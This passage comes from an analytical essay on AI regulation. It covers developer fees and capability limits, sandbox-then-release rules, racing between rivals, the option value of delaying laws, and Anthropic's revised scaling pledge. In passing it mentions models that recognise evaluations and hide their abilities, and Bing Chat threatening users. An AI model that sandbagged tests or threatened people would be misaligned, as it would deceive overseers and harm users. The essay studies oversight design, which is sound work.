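The proof has the same two parts as the speed-limit proof. If the developer learns nothing, it will not pay more than it expects to gain, so no rule can guarantee the public more than the largest combined gain, which is 4.05 here.

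The fee and limit always deliver at least that much. The developer always pays the fee, because it can ignore any news and stop at the limit, so news can't hurt it. As with the speed limit, the public also gains whenever bad news makes the developer stop early. The fee is flat because a charge that rose as the developer continued could make it stop when the public would prefer it to go on.

The table gives the public's expected gain, including the fee.

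| Rule | Developer learns nothing | Slow reassurance up to level 20 | Developer learns the truth at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −4.1 | −23.9 | 17.9 |
| Fee of 3.04 and limit of 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

The last column shows the guarantee's downside. If the developer finds out the truth early, the limit holds back a technology that both sides now want. A regulator with good evidence that companies learn quickly might therefore choose a looser rule. The regulator cannot simply ask the developer how optimistic it is, because a weakly optimistic developer has an incentive to claim strong optimism. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no schedule of payments can reliably separate the two types of developer in the worst case.

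The regulator accepts a limit of 4.5, above the public's own best level of 3, because the fee makes up for the extra risk. If the regulator cannot charge a fee, or cares little about the money, the limit should be 3, which guarantees the public only 1.35. This matches the speed limit in their 2026 paper, which has no fee.

#### A limit that moves with the regulator's evidence

A permanent limit would stop a safe technology forever, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call a different kind of tragedy. They find that if the regulator also learns, the best rule keeps the fee and moves the limit only when the regulator's beliefs change. In the example, if the regulator lowers its estimate of harm from 10% to 5% and expects no further news, it should raise the limit from 4.5 to 9.5. If its estimate rises to 20%, the limit should drop to 2, or stay at the current level if development has already passed 2.

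A regulator with no evidence of its own has to leave the limit where it started, however much the developer knows, so the regulator's own expertise is valuable.

### A developer that disagrees about the risk

Guerreiro and colleagues study a different problem in the May 2026 version of their paper, which is not peer reviewed. Everyone sees the same test results, but the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, who cannot observe exactly how optimistic the developer is. The developer sincerely holds its view and hides no evidence. The paper judges the outcome by the regulator's beliefs.

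In this simplified version of their model, a system gives each user a benefit of 10, which the developer collects in the price. If the system is dangerous, each user adds 110 of harm, spread across the whole population. The regulator puts the chance of danger at 20% and the developer puts it at 5%. The model has two equally important periods. The chance that a first-period trial reveals whether the system is dangerous equals the square root of the share of the population that takes part, so a trial with 4% of people has a 20% chance of revealing it.

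The regulator estimates that each trial user brings an expected loss of 12, which is 22 of harm minus 10 of benefit. If the trial shows that the system is safe, the whole population can use it in the second period, and the chance of this is worth 8 per person. With these figures, the best trial covers 11% of the population. A developer that bore none of the harm would release the system to everyone immediately.

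#### Why taxes fail

The usual remedy for harm to outsiders is to charge the company for it, and Guerreiro and colleagues consider two ways to do this. The first is to charge the developer for the actual damage after it occurs. If the developer shared the regulator's beliefs, this charge would lead it to run exactly the right trial. But a developer that puts the chance of danger at 5% expects to pay only 5.5 per user and to earn 10, so it still releases the system to everyone. The liability that Henry and colleagues recommend for some products has the same weakness if companies underestimate the harm.

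Limited liability makes this worse. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its resources, so it ignores that part of the harm even if it agrees with the regulator about the risk.

The second way is to charge in advance for the damage the regulator expects. The developer then pays 22 per user during the trial, which removes most of the difference. The rest remains because the developer is 95% sure that the trial will clear its system, while the regulator is only 80% sure. The developer therefore values the trial more and enrols 16% of the population instead of 11%. To correct this, the regulator would have to set a higher tax for more optimistic developers, but every developer would then claim to be pessimistic.

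#### Sandbox first, then release or withdrawal

The rule that works starts with a sandbox trial, followed by release or withdrawal, and it limits the number of users instead of setting a price. If the regulator expects the harm to exceed the benefits, it caps the trial at the size it considers best. An optimistic developer always wants at least that many users, so it runs the trial at exactly the cap, and the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes.

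The result depends on the developer being at least as optimistic as the regulator. It also relies on Gans's assumption that harm is proportional to use, which fails if one trial user could cause a catastrophe. If release is irreversible, there is no second stage, so the regulator should approve only systems whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm. In the example, that means approving a system only if the chance of danger is below 9.1%.

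Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of a limited trial. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Claude Mythos model but did not release it to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company had judged broad release irresponsible because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, and wanted to give defenders a head start before others developed similar ones. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats the timing of such a release as a game and notes that existing safety frameworks leave timing out.

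The case shows that a developer sometimes restricts a release without a regulator's order. It is weaker evidence for the two-stage rule, because the delay was partly meant to allow time to repair other people's software, and Anthropic decided who got access and what would justify a wider release.

Guerreiro and colleagues expect liability to work better when developers know much more than regulators and disagree with them only a little, and trials with approval to work better when they disagree a lot. Companies may both know more than regulators and be too optimistic. In that case, a regulator could treat a developer's bad news as a reason to stop, but require its own evidence before accepting good news.

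### When rivals race to release

The models above have a single developer. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) adds a second. This preprint by Yijiashun Qi of the University of Michigan appeared on 31 March 2026. It is not peer reviewed, and Qi describes it as preliminary and incomplete.

Two firms develop similar systems. Quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and a better system does less harm. The first firm to release takes a fixed share of the market, 70% in the main example, so each firm wants to release just before the other. This moves the release date earlier until releasing a poor product first is worth no more than releasing a good one later.

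The table gives Qi's results for five policies. Time is in arbitrary units, and quality runs from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Release date | Quality at release | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.59 |
| Required wait of 0.19 after the firm declares its system finished | 0.38 | 0.17 | −1.14 |
| Tax equal to the social harm | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Binding promises by both firms | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
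| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

The minimum standard achieves the best possible outcome because it removes the reason to hurry. Neither firm can release before its system reaches a quality of 0.93, and after that point both lose by waiting. The tax makes each firm count the harm but leaves the reward for releasing first in place, so it closes only 54% of the gap. Promises work almost as well as the standard if each firm can see when the other breaks them and doing so has consequences. Qi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause when safety measures fall behind as a sign of how hard it is to keep such promises under competition.

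#### Do mandatory delays backfire?

Qi's most surprising result is that a required wait leaves the release date unchanged and makes the product worse. The regulator examines a fixed version, so a firm must stop improving its system when it declares it finished. According to Qi, firms respond to the wait by declaring their systems finished earlier.

The payoffs in the preprint do not imply this. The wait multiplies a firm's payoff from every declaration date by the same discount factor, whether the firm leads or follows. The comparison between leading and following therefore doesn't change, so the declaration date and the quality should stay the same, and the release would come 0.19 later.

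A delay can still lower quality if something outside the rule fixes the release date. Suppose a foreign rival that the rule does not cover will release at time 2, and the regulated firm has to release then too. A required wait of 0.5 then forces the firm to freeze its system at time 1.5 instead of 2, and quality falls from 0.86 to 0.78. Gan's deadline, meant to keep a rival from taking the lead, could have this effect if each new system also had to go through a fixed review period. Qi adds that quality does not fall if the firm can keep improving its system during the wait.

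The preprint also has both firms releasing at 0.38. Under its own payoffs, though, a firm that expects its rival to release at 0.38 would earn about 0.15 by releasing at the same time and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40. Only one firm should therefore rush its release, and the race probably does less damage than the first row of the table suggests.

A larger doubt is that Qi's model assumes more development always makes a system less harmful. That is reasonable for reliability, but further development usually makes an AI system more able to help an attacker. A quality standard for dangerous capabilities would therefore have to measure safeguards rather than performance. Qi points out that the EU has struggled even to agree technical standards for its AI Act, and a standard that nobody can define precisely may have the same effect as a delay.

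#### More competitors, earlier release

More firms make the race worse. In Qi's example, adding a third firm moves the first release from 0.38 to 0.17, because a firm that isn't first now shares the rest of the market with another. Gries and Naudé expected AGI research to be too slow and expensive for all but governments and a few very large companies, which would make coordination easier. The field may already be larger than they expected. Qi cites the research institute Epoch AI, which counted 12 developers that had trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025. However, only close rivals create the pressure in Qi's model, and not all 12 are close to the frontier.

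### Who should run the check, and where?

These results favour having someone outside the developer decide whether a flag stops a release. In the base example, the 80% test is worth nothing to society if the developer can override a flag, while an outside test that detects only 60% of dangerous models is worth 3.84 if its flags are binding.

Outside control over the decision is not enough if the developer runs the test. Each percentage point of detection is worth 0.08 to society but only 0.004 to a developer that bears 10 of the loss, so the developer has little reason to pay for thorough testing. Its staff may still be best at drawing out the model's abilities. Outside evaluators could work inside the company, with access to its staff and tools, and report to someone who can stop the next step. Buhai's prediction about silence before major releases suggests that their access should be continuous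 and independent of the company's publication schedule.

The right time to check depends on which step the developer cannot undo. If raising capability is irreversible, as Koh and Sanguanmoo assume, the check should come before each large increase in scale, which means before and during training. The regulator then needs its own evidence before raising the limit, because it cannot rely on the developer's assurances.

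For harms that appear through use and that the developer can reverse, the two-stage rule puts the main check between a limited release and a wide one. The regulator sets the number of users and reads the results.

Competition affects the form of the check more than its placement. Requiring a system to meet a standard before release reduces the reward for rushing, while a fixed waiting period may achieve little unless someone uses the time to test or repair the system.

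## Should the rule-maker wait as well?

A quality standard or a limit on scale requires a law or a regulator's order, and a law is hard to undo. Companies hire staff and design products to comply, and a legislature may take years to correct a mistake. The option value of waiting therefore applies to governments as well as to developers. Some writers on AI policy conclude that governments should wait, and others that they should start preparing at once.

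### The case against passing bills now

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues for holding back on legislation while a market is young. Nobody yet knows where the problems will arise, he says, so a law written to catch up with the technology may regulate the wrong thing. He is answering the many people who see the "pacing problem", in which technology moves faster than law, as a reason to legislate quickly. Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets.

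His next premise is that regulators hold a "regulatory real option". He quotes the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who point out that a firm considering a new technology chooses between adopting it now and deferring the decision. A government considering a bill has the same choice. It should count the flexibility it would give up by acting, along with the bill's immediate benefits and costs.

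The argument also depends on new rules causing lasting harm. Rinehart implies this when he warns that poorly conceived state laws could leave people worse off than before, but he does not explain why legislators could not repeal them. If repeal were easy, a government would give up little flexibility by passing a law.

Winter and Bullock (2026) give the missing reason in *Radical Optionality*, although they reach a different conclusion. They argue that regulatory systems are harder to change than people expect. One of their examples is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in the summer of 2024 and the governor vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had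 become law, California would have needed another law to correct the threshold.

Rinehart's last premise is that waiting does not leave the public unprotected. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that relate to AI, and also points to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. He thinks speculative risks call for federal rules, and that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

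This premise is weakest where the danger is new. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic restricted access to it, but Winter and Bullock think it would probably have been legal to release a similarly capable model to everyone without warning. Detection also helps only while someone can still act on it, and no one can once a model's weights are public.

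### When the rule and the harm are both hard to undo

The argument against waiting is that the technology becomes irreversible in the meantime. Businesses and schools come to depend on it, as cities came to depend on the car in Collingridge's example, or a foreign government steals a model's weights. A rule-maker therefore has to compare two kinds of irreversibility.

Suppose a rule costs society 2 in each period it is in force. If the technology is harmful, it does damage of 10 per period without the rule and none with it. There are two periods, and at the end of the first everyone learns whether the technology is harmful. The table gives the chance of harm above which the government should pass the rule now.

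| | Harm stops once a rule is in force | Harm continues whatever the government does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule is easy to repeal** | 20% (a temporary limit on a hosted chatbot) | 11% (a one-year ban on publishing a model's weights) |
| **Rule is impossible to repeal** | 33% (a permanent licensing law for hosted chatbots) | 20% (a permanent treaty against publishing weights) |

In the bottom left cell, passing the rule now costs 4 for certain. If the technology is harmful, waiting costs 10 in the first period and another 2 in the second, when the government passes the rule. If p is the chance of harm, the expected costs are equal when 12p = 4, so p is 33%. In the top right cell, waiting costs 20 if the technology is harmful. Passing the rule now costs 2, plus another 2 if the technology proves harmful and the government keeps the rule. The expected costs are equal when 20p = 2 + 2p, so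 p is 11%.

On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, the threshold is 20%, the same as if the government could not learn anything. If it can undo both mistakes, neither choice closes off the other, and if it can undo neither, the news at the end of the first period comes too late to use. Irreversibility is therefore no reason to favor either choice unless someone shows that one is harder to undo than the other.

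The thresholds depend heavily on how long the effects last. If the second period is ten times as long as the first, the threshold in the bottom left cell rises from 33% to 73%, and the one in the top right cell falls from 11% to about 2%. Rinehart's advice suits the bottom left cell, and most of his remedies, such as recalls and consumer protection cases, work after a harm has appeared. His advice is poor for the right-hand column, which contains the dangers that most worry advocates of early checks.

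The example also assumes that the rule works. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the long-term risk of catastrophe, because research would continue in authoritarian states. If the rule stops only half the damage, the threshold in the top right cell rises from 11% to 25%.

### Buying the ability to act later

Winter and Bullock recommend that governments avoid heavy rules for now and spend freely on the ability to make good ones later, an approach they call radical optionality. They base this on the assumptions that AI may bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, and that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight. They also assume that building the capacity for that oversight will take years, so a government that waits for unmistakable danger will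 start too late.

Rinehart's government keeps its option open by doing nothing, whereas theirs has to pay to do so. Their proposals are mostly for the United States, with some for the EU.

| Area | What Winter and Bullock propose |
|---|---|
| Information | Developers report sensitive safety information to a federal office and publish the rest; later, independent auditors verify it |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection for staff who report serious dangers to the government, even when no company has broken the law |
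| Sharing | Secure channels between agencies and allied governments, and assurance that developers may exchange safety information without breaching competition law |
| Flexible rules | Requirements that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs; an agency, which can update definitions quickly, decides what counts as a frontier model |
| Testing | A permanent legal basis and more money for the US government's AI testing centre, and subsidies for independent testers |
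| Security | Government standards for protecting model weights, with compliance as a condition of federal contracts |
| Staff | Faster hiring, better pay and a reserve corps of private experts whom the government can call on in an emergency |
| State laws | No blanket federal ban on state AI laws before a federal replacement exists |

Most of these measures would cost companies little. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government would bear most of the cost, which is what makes the proposal "radical". Winter and Bullock argue that if the change from AI could rival the industrial revolution, a measure with a 95% chance of being useless is still worth paying for.

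The last row of the table applies the argument to a ban on regulation. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium that, in its original form, would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Such a ban gives up the option to regulate, though supporters of waiting might see it as a way to keep options open. Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count), so it would probably not have reversed the ban quickly or put federal rules in its place.

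In the bottom left cell, where the chance of harm is 25%, passing the rule now costs 4, while waiting and then learning the truth costs 3. Waiting without learning anything costs 4.5, because the government goes through a period of possible harm and still doesn't know the truth. Without the information, then, it does better to pass the rule now. A reporting requirement that lets the government learn the truth while it waits is therefore worth up to 1, or half of what the heavy rule costs in one period.

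Winter and Bullock answer the objection that a government with regulatory tools will look for reasons to use them. They rely on oversight by elected bodies and admit that they cannot rule out abuse. They leave out expanded emergency powers, which many people would expect them to include, because a government might abuse those powers, for example to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, in which the government appeared to them to be punishing the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

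That caution is reasonable, but a government with good information and expert staff still cannot stop a dangerous model without the legal power to do so, and it may not get a new law through Congress in time. Of the measures in the table, requirements that take effect on a stated trigger do the most to solve this problem, because legislators debate them before the emergency. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, adds that the strategy is compatible with stricter liability for AI companies, which courts can apply without waiting for a regulator.

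### Rules that expect to change

A government can also make its rules easier to undo, which moves it from the bottom row of the table to the top. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this as the default for new technologies. The paper cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's idea that regulation is itself a kind of technology. Like any other technology, it has both benefits, in this case lower risk, and harms.

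The paper matches its tools to four features of new technologies. People know little about them at first, so regulators should later compare each rule's effects with what they expected. The technologies keep changing, so regulators should also review the rules at regular intervals and update them repeatedly. Some carry a small chance of an extreme outcome, and for these the paper suggests working through scenarios in advance, since a review after the event would come too late. Finally, companies and users may evade a rule or campaign against it, so regulators should plan to cope with some of the harm as well as prevent it.

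A review date by itself does not make a rule reversible. In the bottom left cell, a review certain to remove a useless rule lowers the threshold for acting now from 33% to 20%. If the review has only an even chance of removing it, the threshold is 27%. An expiry date would do more than a review, because the legislature would have to vote to keep the rule instead of voting to remove it. But a useful rule would also lapse if the legislature failed to act.

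It matters which parts of a law a regulator can change. Winter and Bullock point to the EU's AI Act, which lets officials update its annexes and procedures but not its core definitions. The act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and developers are often unsure whether changing an existing model creates a new one with its own obligations.

Reviews can also come too often. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, a requirement to reassess models every three months led staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. In 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. A regulator with fewer staff and less access would probably run into the same problem sooner.

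### Does waiting bring evidence?

All the thresholds above assume that the truth comes out at the end of the first period, whether or not the government has acted. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that a government can make strong evidence harder to get by demanding it before passing any rule.

Their main reason is that companies hold much of the evidence and have little incentive to share it, or even to write it down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies how an opposing lawyer could use an engineer's email about a possible fault. They also describe Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the decisions that caused them.

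Evidence from experience can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, a record that had encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings. Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

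Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. The researchers accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to pass process rules now, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

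This narrows the disagreement. One of their targets is a 2024 article in which seventeen researchers ask for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. An option theorist would say much the same about any rule that is hard to repeal. A duty to report incidents commits a government to very little, so the standard need not apply to it. Rinehart doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of rule when he advises against passing AI bills, and his argument is weak for process rules such as incident reporting.

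Casper and colleagues list fifteen process requirements and compare how seven jurisdictions had adopted them as of February 2025. By their count, the EU had nine fully in place, while the UK and the United States each had one, a government institute for AI safety. California and New York have since passed laws that require frontier developers to publish their safety plans. California's law also protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks.

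Casper and colleagues claim that process rules have almost no downside, but they do not measure the cost. They respond to the worry about burden by noting that the major developers have already promised to do much of what such rules would require. They respond to the objection that reports could lead to heavier regulation later by saying this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers.

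Even a company that looks for evidence may not find it in time. When Anthropic (2026) announced its new policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in tests for biological weapons risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the same results do not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

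This is a serious problem for any argument for waiting. If the chance of learning the truth by the end of the first period is only one in four, the threshold in the bottom left cell falls from 33% to 24%, close to the 20% that applies when nobody learns anything. By July 2026, waiting had given governments some information about the risks of testing that they lacked a year earlier, but it came from the break-in at Hugging Face, after an outside company had already been harmed.

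### Would anyone use the option?

Waiting makes sense only if the government is likely enough to act when the evidence arrives. In the bottom left cell, at a 25% chance of harm, waiting beats passing the rule now only if the government is more than 50% likely to legislate once it learns of the harm. A divided legislature might be less likely than that to act, and an industry that has grown in the meantime will have more money to oppose the bill.

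Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, study this problem in business strategy. The holder of a financial option can see its market price, cannot influence the underlying share's value, and faces a fixed expiry date. A company developing a new product has none of these advantages. Its own work changes the product's prospects, so it can always try another design or group of customers.

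Adner and Levinthal call this the impossibility of proving failure. A missed target shows only that the team did not succeed with the time and money it had. Its managers, whose careers depend on the project, will ask for more of both. Staff at one technology firm spoke of a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally decided to end but kept reprieving. A firm that invests on the assumption that it can stop, but then doesn't, may lose money on a project that looked sound on paper.

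Their remedy is to set the stopping criteria and deadlines before the first investment. The drawback is that a firm that sticks to its criteria will sometimes abandon a project that has just revealed an unexpected opportunity. In Tewari's summary of their position, an option must include a credible right, a limited loss and a meaningful later decision.

The same reasoning applies to governments that postpone a law. An opponent of regulation can always say that the evidence needs more study, just as a project team can always say that success needs more time. A government that has not decided in advance what evidence would make it act will find it hard to reject that argument.

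#### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic tried to fix the criteria in advance with its safety policy. The first version, in 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote the company describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. They take this to imply a pause if the safeguards were not ready.

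In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company says this situation has not yet arisen.

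Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can show they have contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise does not cover a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, where the pressure to go ahead is strongest.

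The old pledge was also looser than it seemed, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones, as Williams and Freund point out. They note that the company has not weakened any safeguard already in place, and they prefer an honest statement of Anthropic's limits to a promise it would not have kept. Still, they think dropping the pledge makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

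In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Formally, it still has the option, since a real option is a right without a duty. But it gave up most of its advance commitment to use that right, and Adner and Levinthal consider such commitment essential.

The company's record under the old criteria is mixed. In May 2025 it adopted stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons while still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, so the trigger worked. The company said the cost of those safeguards was reasonable. It withdrew the commitment before reaching levels at which compliance might have been impossible without help from others. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a developer may stop without a binding pledge, but it lasted eleven days and followed an incident.

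A law is much harder to change than a company's own policy, which the company can change with its board's approval. This is a drawback in Rinehart's argument but an advantage here, because companies can expect the law to apply when the trigger occurs. A law could fix the duty to stop and let an agency update the tests that trigger it, as Winter and Bullock suggest for the definition of a frontier model. The law would also need to have someone other than the developer decide when a model has crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, since the declaration would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

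## What can the models say when the probabilities are disputed?

A legal trigger, like every threshold in these models, depends on someone's estimate of how dangerous a system is. One objection is that these estimates are guesses that differ widely. Gan cites chances of catastrophe ranging from 5% to 75%. These figures cover different events and periods, so some of the gap may not reflect disagreement, but it is hard to tell how much.

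Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, they advise that such limits should inform decisions about an AI model but not determine them. They also warn that these limits give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

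The models can still help if their advice stays the same over a wide range of guesses. For some decisions it does.

### Agreeing on a test without agreeing on the risk

In the base example, releasing a safe model gains 10 and releasing a dangerous one loses 200, so release is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below 4.8%. Suppose an optimist puts that chance at 3% and a pessimist at 10%. They would assess the 80% test, which wrongly flags 10% of safe models, as follows.

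| | Optimist (3%) | Pessimist (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice without the test | release | withhold |
| Value of the test | 3.83 | 4.10 |
| Chance of danger after a clean result | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Chance of danger after a flag | 20% | 47% |
| Choice after a clean result | release | release |
| Choice after a flag | withhold | withhold |

The optimist and the pessimist disagree about whether to release the model, but both should be willing to pay almost the same amount for the test. The optimist values it because it could stop a bad release, and the pessimist because it could allow a good one. After the test, they still disagree about the probability but agree on what to do.

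The test has a positive value for any prior between about 0.6% and 18%. Below 4.8% its value is 161p − 1, where p is the prior, because the developer would otherwise release the model. Above 4.8% it is 9 − 49p, because the developer would otherwise withhold it. The value peaks at 6.67 when the prior is 4.8%, because releasing and withholding would then be equally good without the test. If the test costs 2, it is worth running for any prior between about 1.9% and 14%.

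The width of this range depends on the accuracy of the test. At the break-even point, the odds of danger (the chance of danger divided by the chance of safety) are 1 to 20. A flag multiplies the odds by 8, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and a clean result divides them by 4.5. The test is useful if either result would move the odds across the break-even point, so it is useful for prior odds anywhere within a 36-fold range (8 × 4.5). The table gives the range for four tests, including the pre-training forecast from the comparison of stages and the test that some models recognise and in which others fail to reveal their abilities.

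| Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Priors at which the test has value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before training | 15% | 10% | 3.2% to 5.0% | 0.48 |
| Test weakened by hiding and poor elicitation | 30% | 10% | 1.6% to 6.0% | 1.90 |
| The 80% test | 80% | 10% | 0.6% to 18% | 6.67 |
| A much better test | 95% | 5% | 0.3% to 49% | 8.57 |

The forecast before training is useful only to people who already nearly agree. Disputed probabilities therefore weaken the case for very early checks, unless a flag only triggers a better test. They also strengthen the case for making tests more accurate, because more people have reason to accept a more accurate test. If 5% and 75% were estimates of the same event, their odds would differ by a factor of 57. Even the 80% test, with its 36-fold range, could not be useful to both sides, whatever the gain and the loss. The best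 test in the table has a 361-fold range and could in principle be useful to both.

All of this assumes that both sides trust the test. If the pessimist believes that the detection rate is only 30%, a clean result lowers their estimated chance of danger from 10% to 8%. They would still withhold the model, so the test has no value to them.

Disagreement about the size of the loss causes a similar problem. Raising the loss from 200 to 2,000 lowers the range of priors at which the test is useful to between about 0.06% and 2.2%. At the original prior of 4%, the value of the test falls from 5.44 to zero, because a clean result still leaves a 0.9% chance of danger and release is now worthwhile only below 0.5%. If the test costs 2, it is worth buying at priors between about 0.19% and 1.7% for the larger loss, and between 1.9% and 14% for the smaller. These ranges don't overlap, so two people who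 share a prior but differ tenfold about the loss will never both want to pay 2 for this test. People who differ about both can agree if their differences offset each other, as when one fears a 10% chance of losing 200 and the other a 1% chance of losing 2,000.

### How bad would it have to be?

Break-even analysis starts from the cost of a check and works back to the risk that would justify it. The analyst asks how likely, or how large, the harm would have to be for the check to pay, and then whether anyone seriously believes it is smaller than that. For a developer that would otherwise release the model, the break-even probability is:

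$$p = \frac{c + fB}{sL + fB}$$

Here c is the cost of the check, s and f are its detection and false-alarm rates, B is the gain from a safe model and L is the loss from a dangerous one. The 1.9% above comes from this formula. For a given probability, the formula also gives the smallest loss at which the check is worth running. There is a largest loss too, above which the developer does better to withhold the model without testing it. For the 80% test at a cost of 2, the limits are as follows.

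| Chance of danger | The test pays if the loss is at least | Withholding untested is better if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 305 |
| 4% | 93 | 830 |
| 1% | 370 | 3,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,700 | 35,000 |

Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous can ask whether a dangerous model would do at least 37 times as much harm as a safe one does good. That may be easier than estimating the exact loss.

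For a government, the calculation can be simpler still. Suppose, with invented figures, that compulsory testing costs £500 million a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would do £5 trillion of damage. Testing then pays if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least one in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. People who put that chance at 1% should support testing if they think it would remove a hundredth of the risk. At 0.1%, it would have to remove a tenth. People who put the chance at 0.005% should oppose the requirement even if testing would remove the risk entirely. People who disagree about the probability therefore need to settle only whether testing would lower it by at least one in 10,000.

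Break-even analysis works best when the break-even figure is far from most people's estimates. If the figure falls in the middle of them, the analysis only identifies what people disagree about. The detection rate also has to be estimated some other way.

Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, consider break-even analysis alongside real options and the precautionary principle. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis suits proposals to regulate AI poorly, because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the possible harm is close to existential. They conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution, in line with the precautionary principle, and that governments should monitor how well the rules work and reopen decisions when new information arrives. They also borrow two ideas from environmental regulation,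 a standard measure of regulatory risk and more careful reasoning where numbers are missing.

Break-even analysis can show that a measure is worthwhile on almost anyone's estimate of the probabilities, and real-options analysis covers measures that a government could take later. Precaution is for the cases that neither method settles. Gibson and Tang advise both caution about AI and policies that can be reversed, but these aims can conflict. A permanent licensing law is cautious but very hard to reverse, while a strict rule with an expiry date comes closer to meeting both aims.

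### Planning for the worst case

Another approach is to choose without settling on a probability. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is the best available. Applied to outcomes, it is very crude. In the base example, the worst result is a loss of 200 whether the model is released immediately or tested first, because the test misses some dangerous models. Withholding loses nothing, so it is always the maximin choice, even if the chance of danger is one in a billion. Someone following this rule would also never pay for a test that can miss a dangerous model.

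A more reasonable version applies the rule to expected values. The chooser lists the probabilities that nobody can rule out, calculates each option's expected value at each of them, and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This is one way to represent ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds beyond the dislike of risk. In a standard example, people can bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and black. Many prefer the first urn, and they still prefer it when betting on black, although red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance in the second.

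The table applies this version to the base example, with a test that costs 2. The last column instead uses a rule that minimises regret, which is the gap between an option's expected value and that of the best option at the same probability.

| Option | Lowest expected value, danger 1% to 10% | Lowest expected value, danger 1% to 20% | Largest regret, danger 1% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −11 | −32 | 32 |
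| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 7.9 |
| Test, then follow the result | 2.1 | −2.8 | 2.8 |

If nobody can rule out any probability between 1% and 10%, maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, favours testing. If the range extends to 20%, maximin favours withholding the model. Only the highest estimate affects this choice, because release and testing both do worst there. The regret rule also counts the benefit lost by withholding a safe model, and it still favours testing.

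A chooser with a less extreme form of ambiguity aversion puts some weight on both the top and the bottom of the range. In this example, equal weights on 1% and 10% lead to the same choices as a prior of 5.5%. The aversion makes the chooser act as if the danger were more likely, which changes the value of the test.

Worst-case reasoning doesn't settle disputes about probabilities, because someone still has to decide whether 20% should be among the probabilities considered. Even Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit requires a starting estimate of harm, and Gan's guarantee requires a lower bound on the productivity of safety research.

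### When to act before the evidence is in

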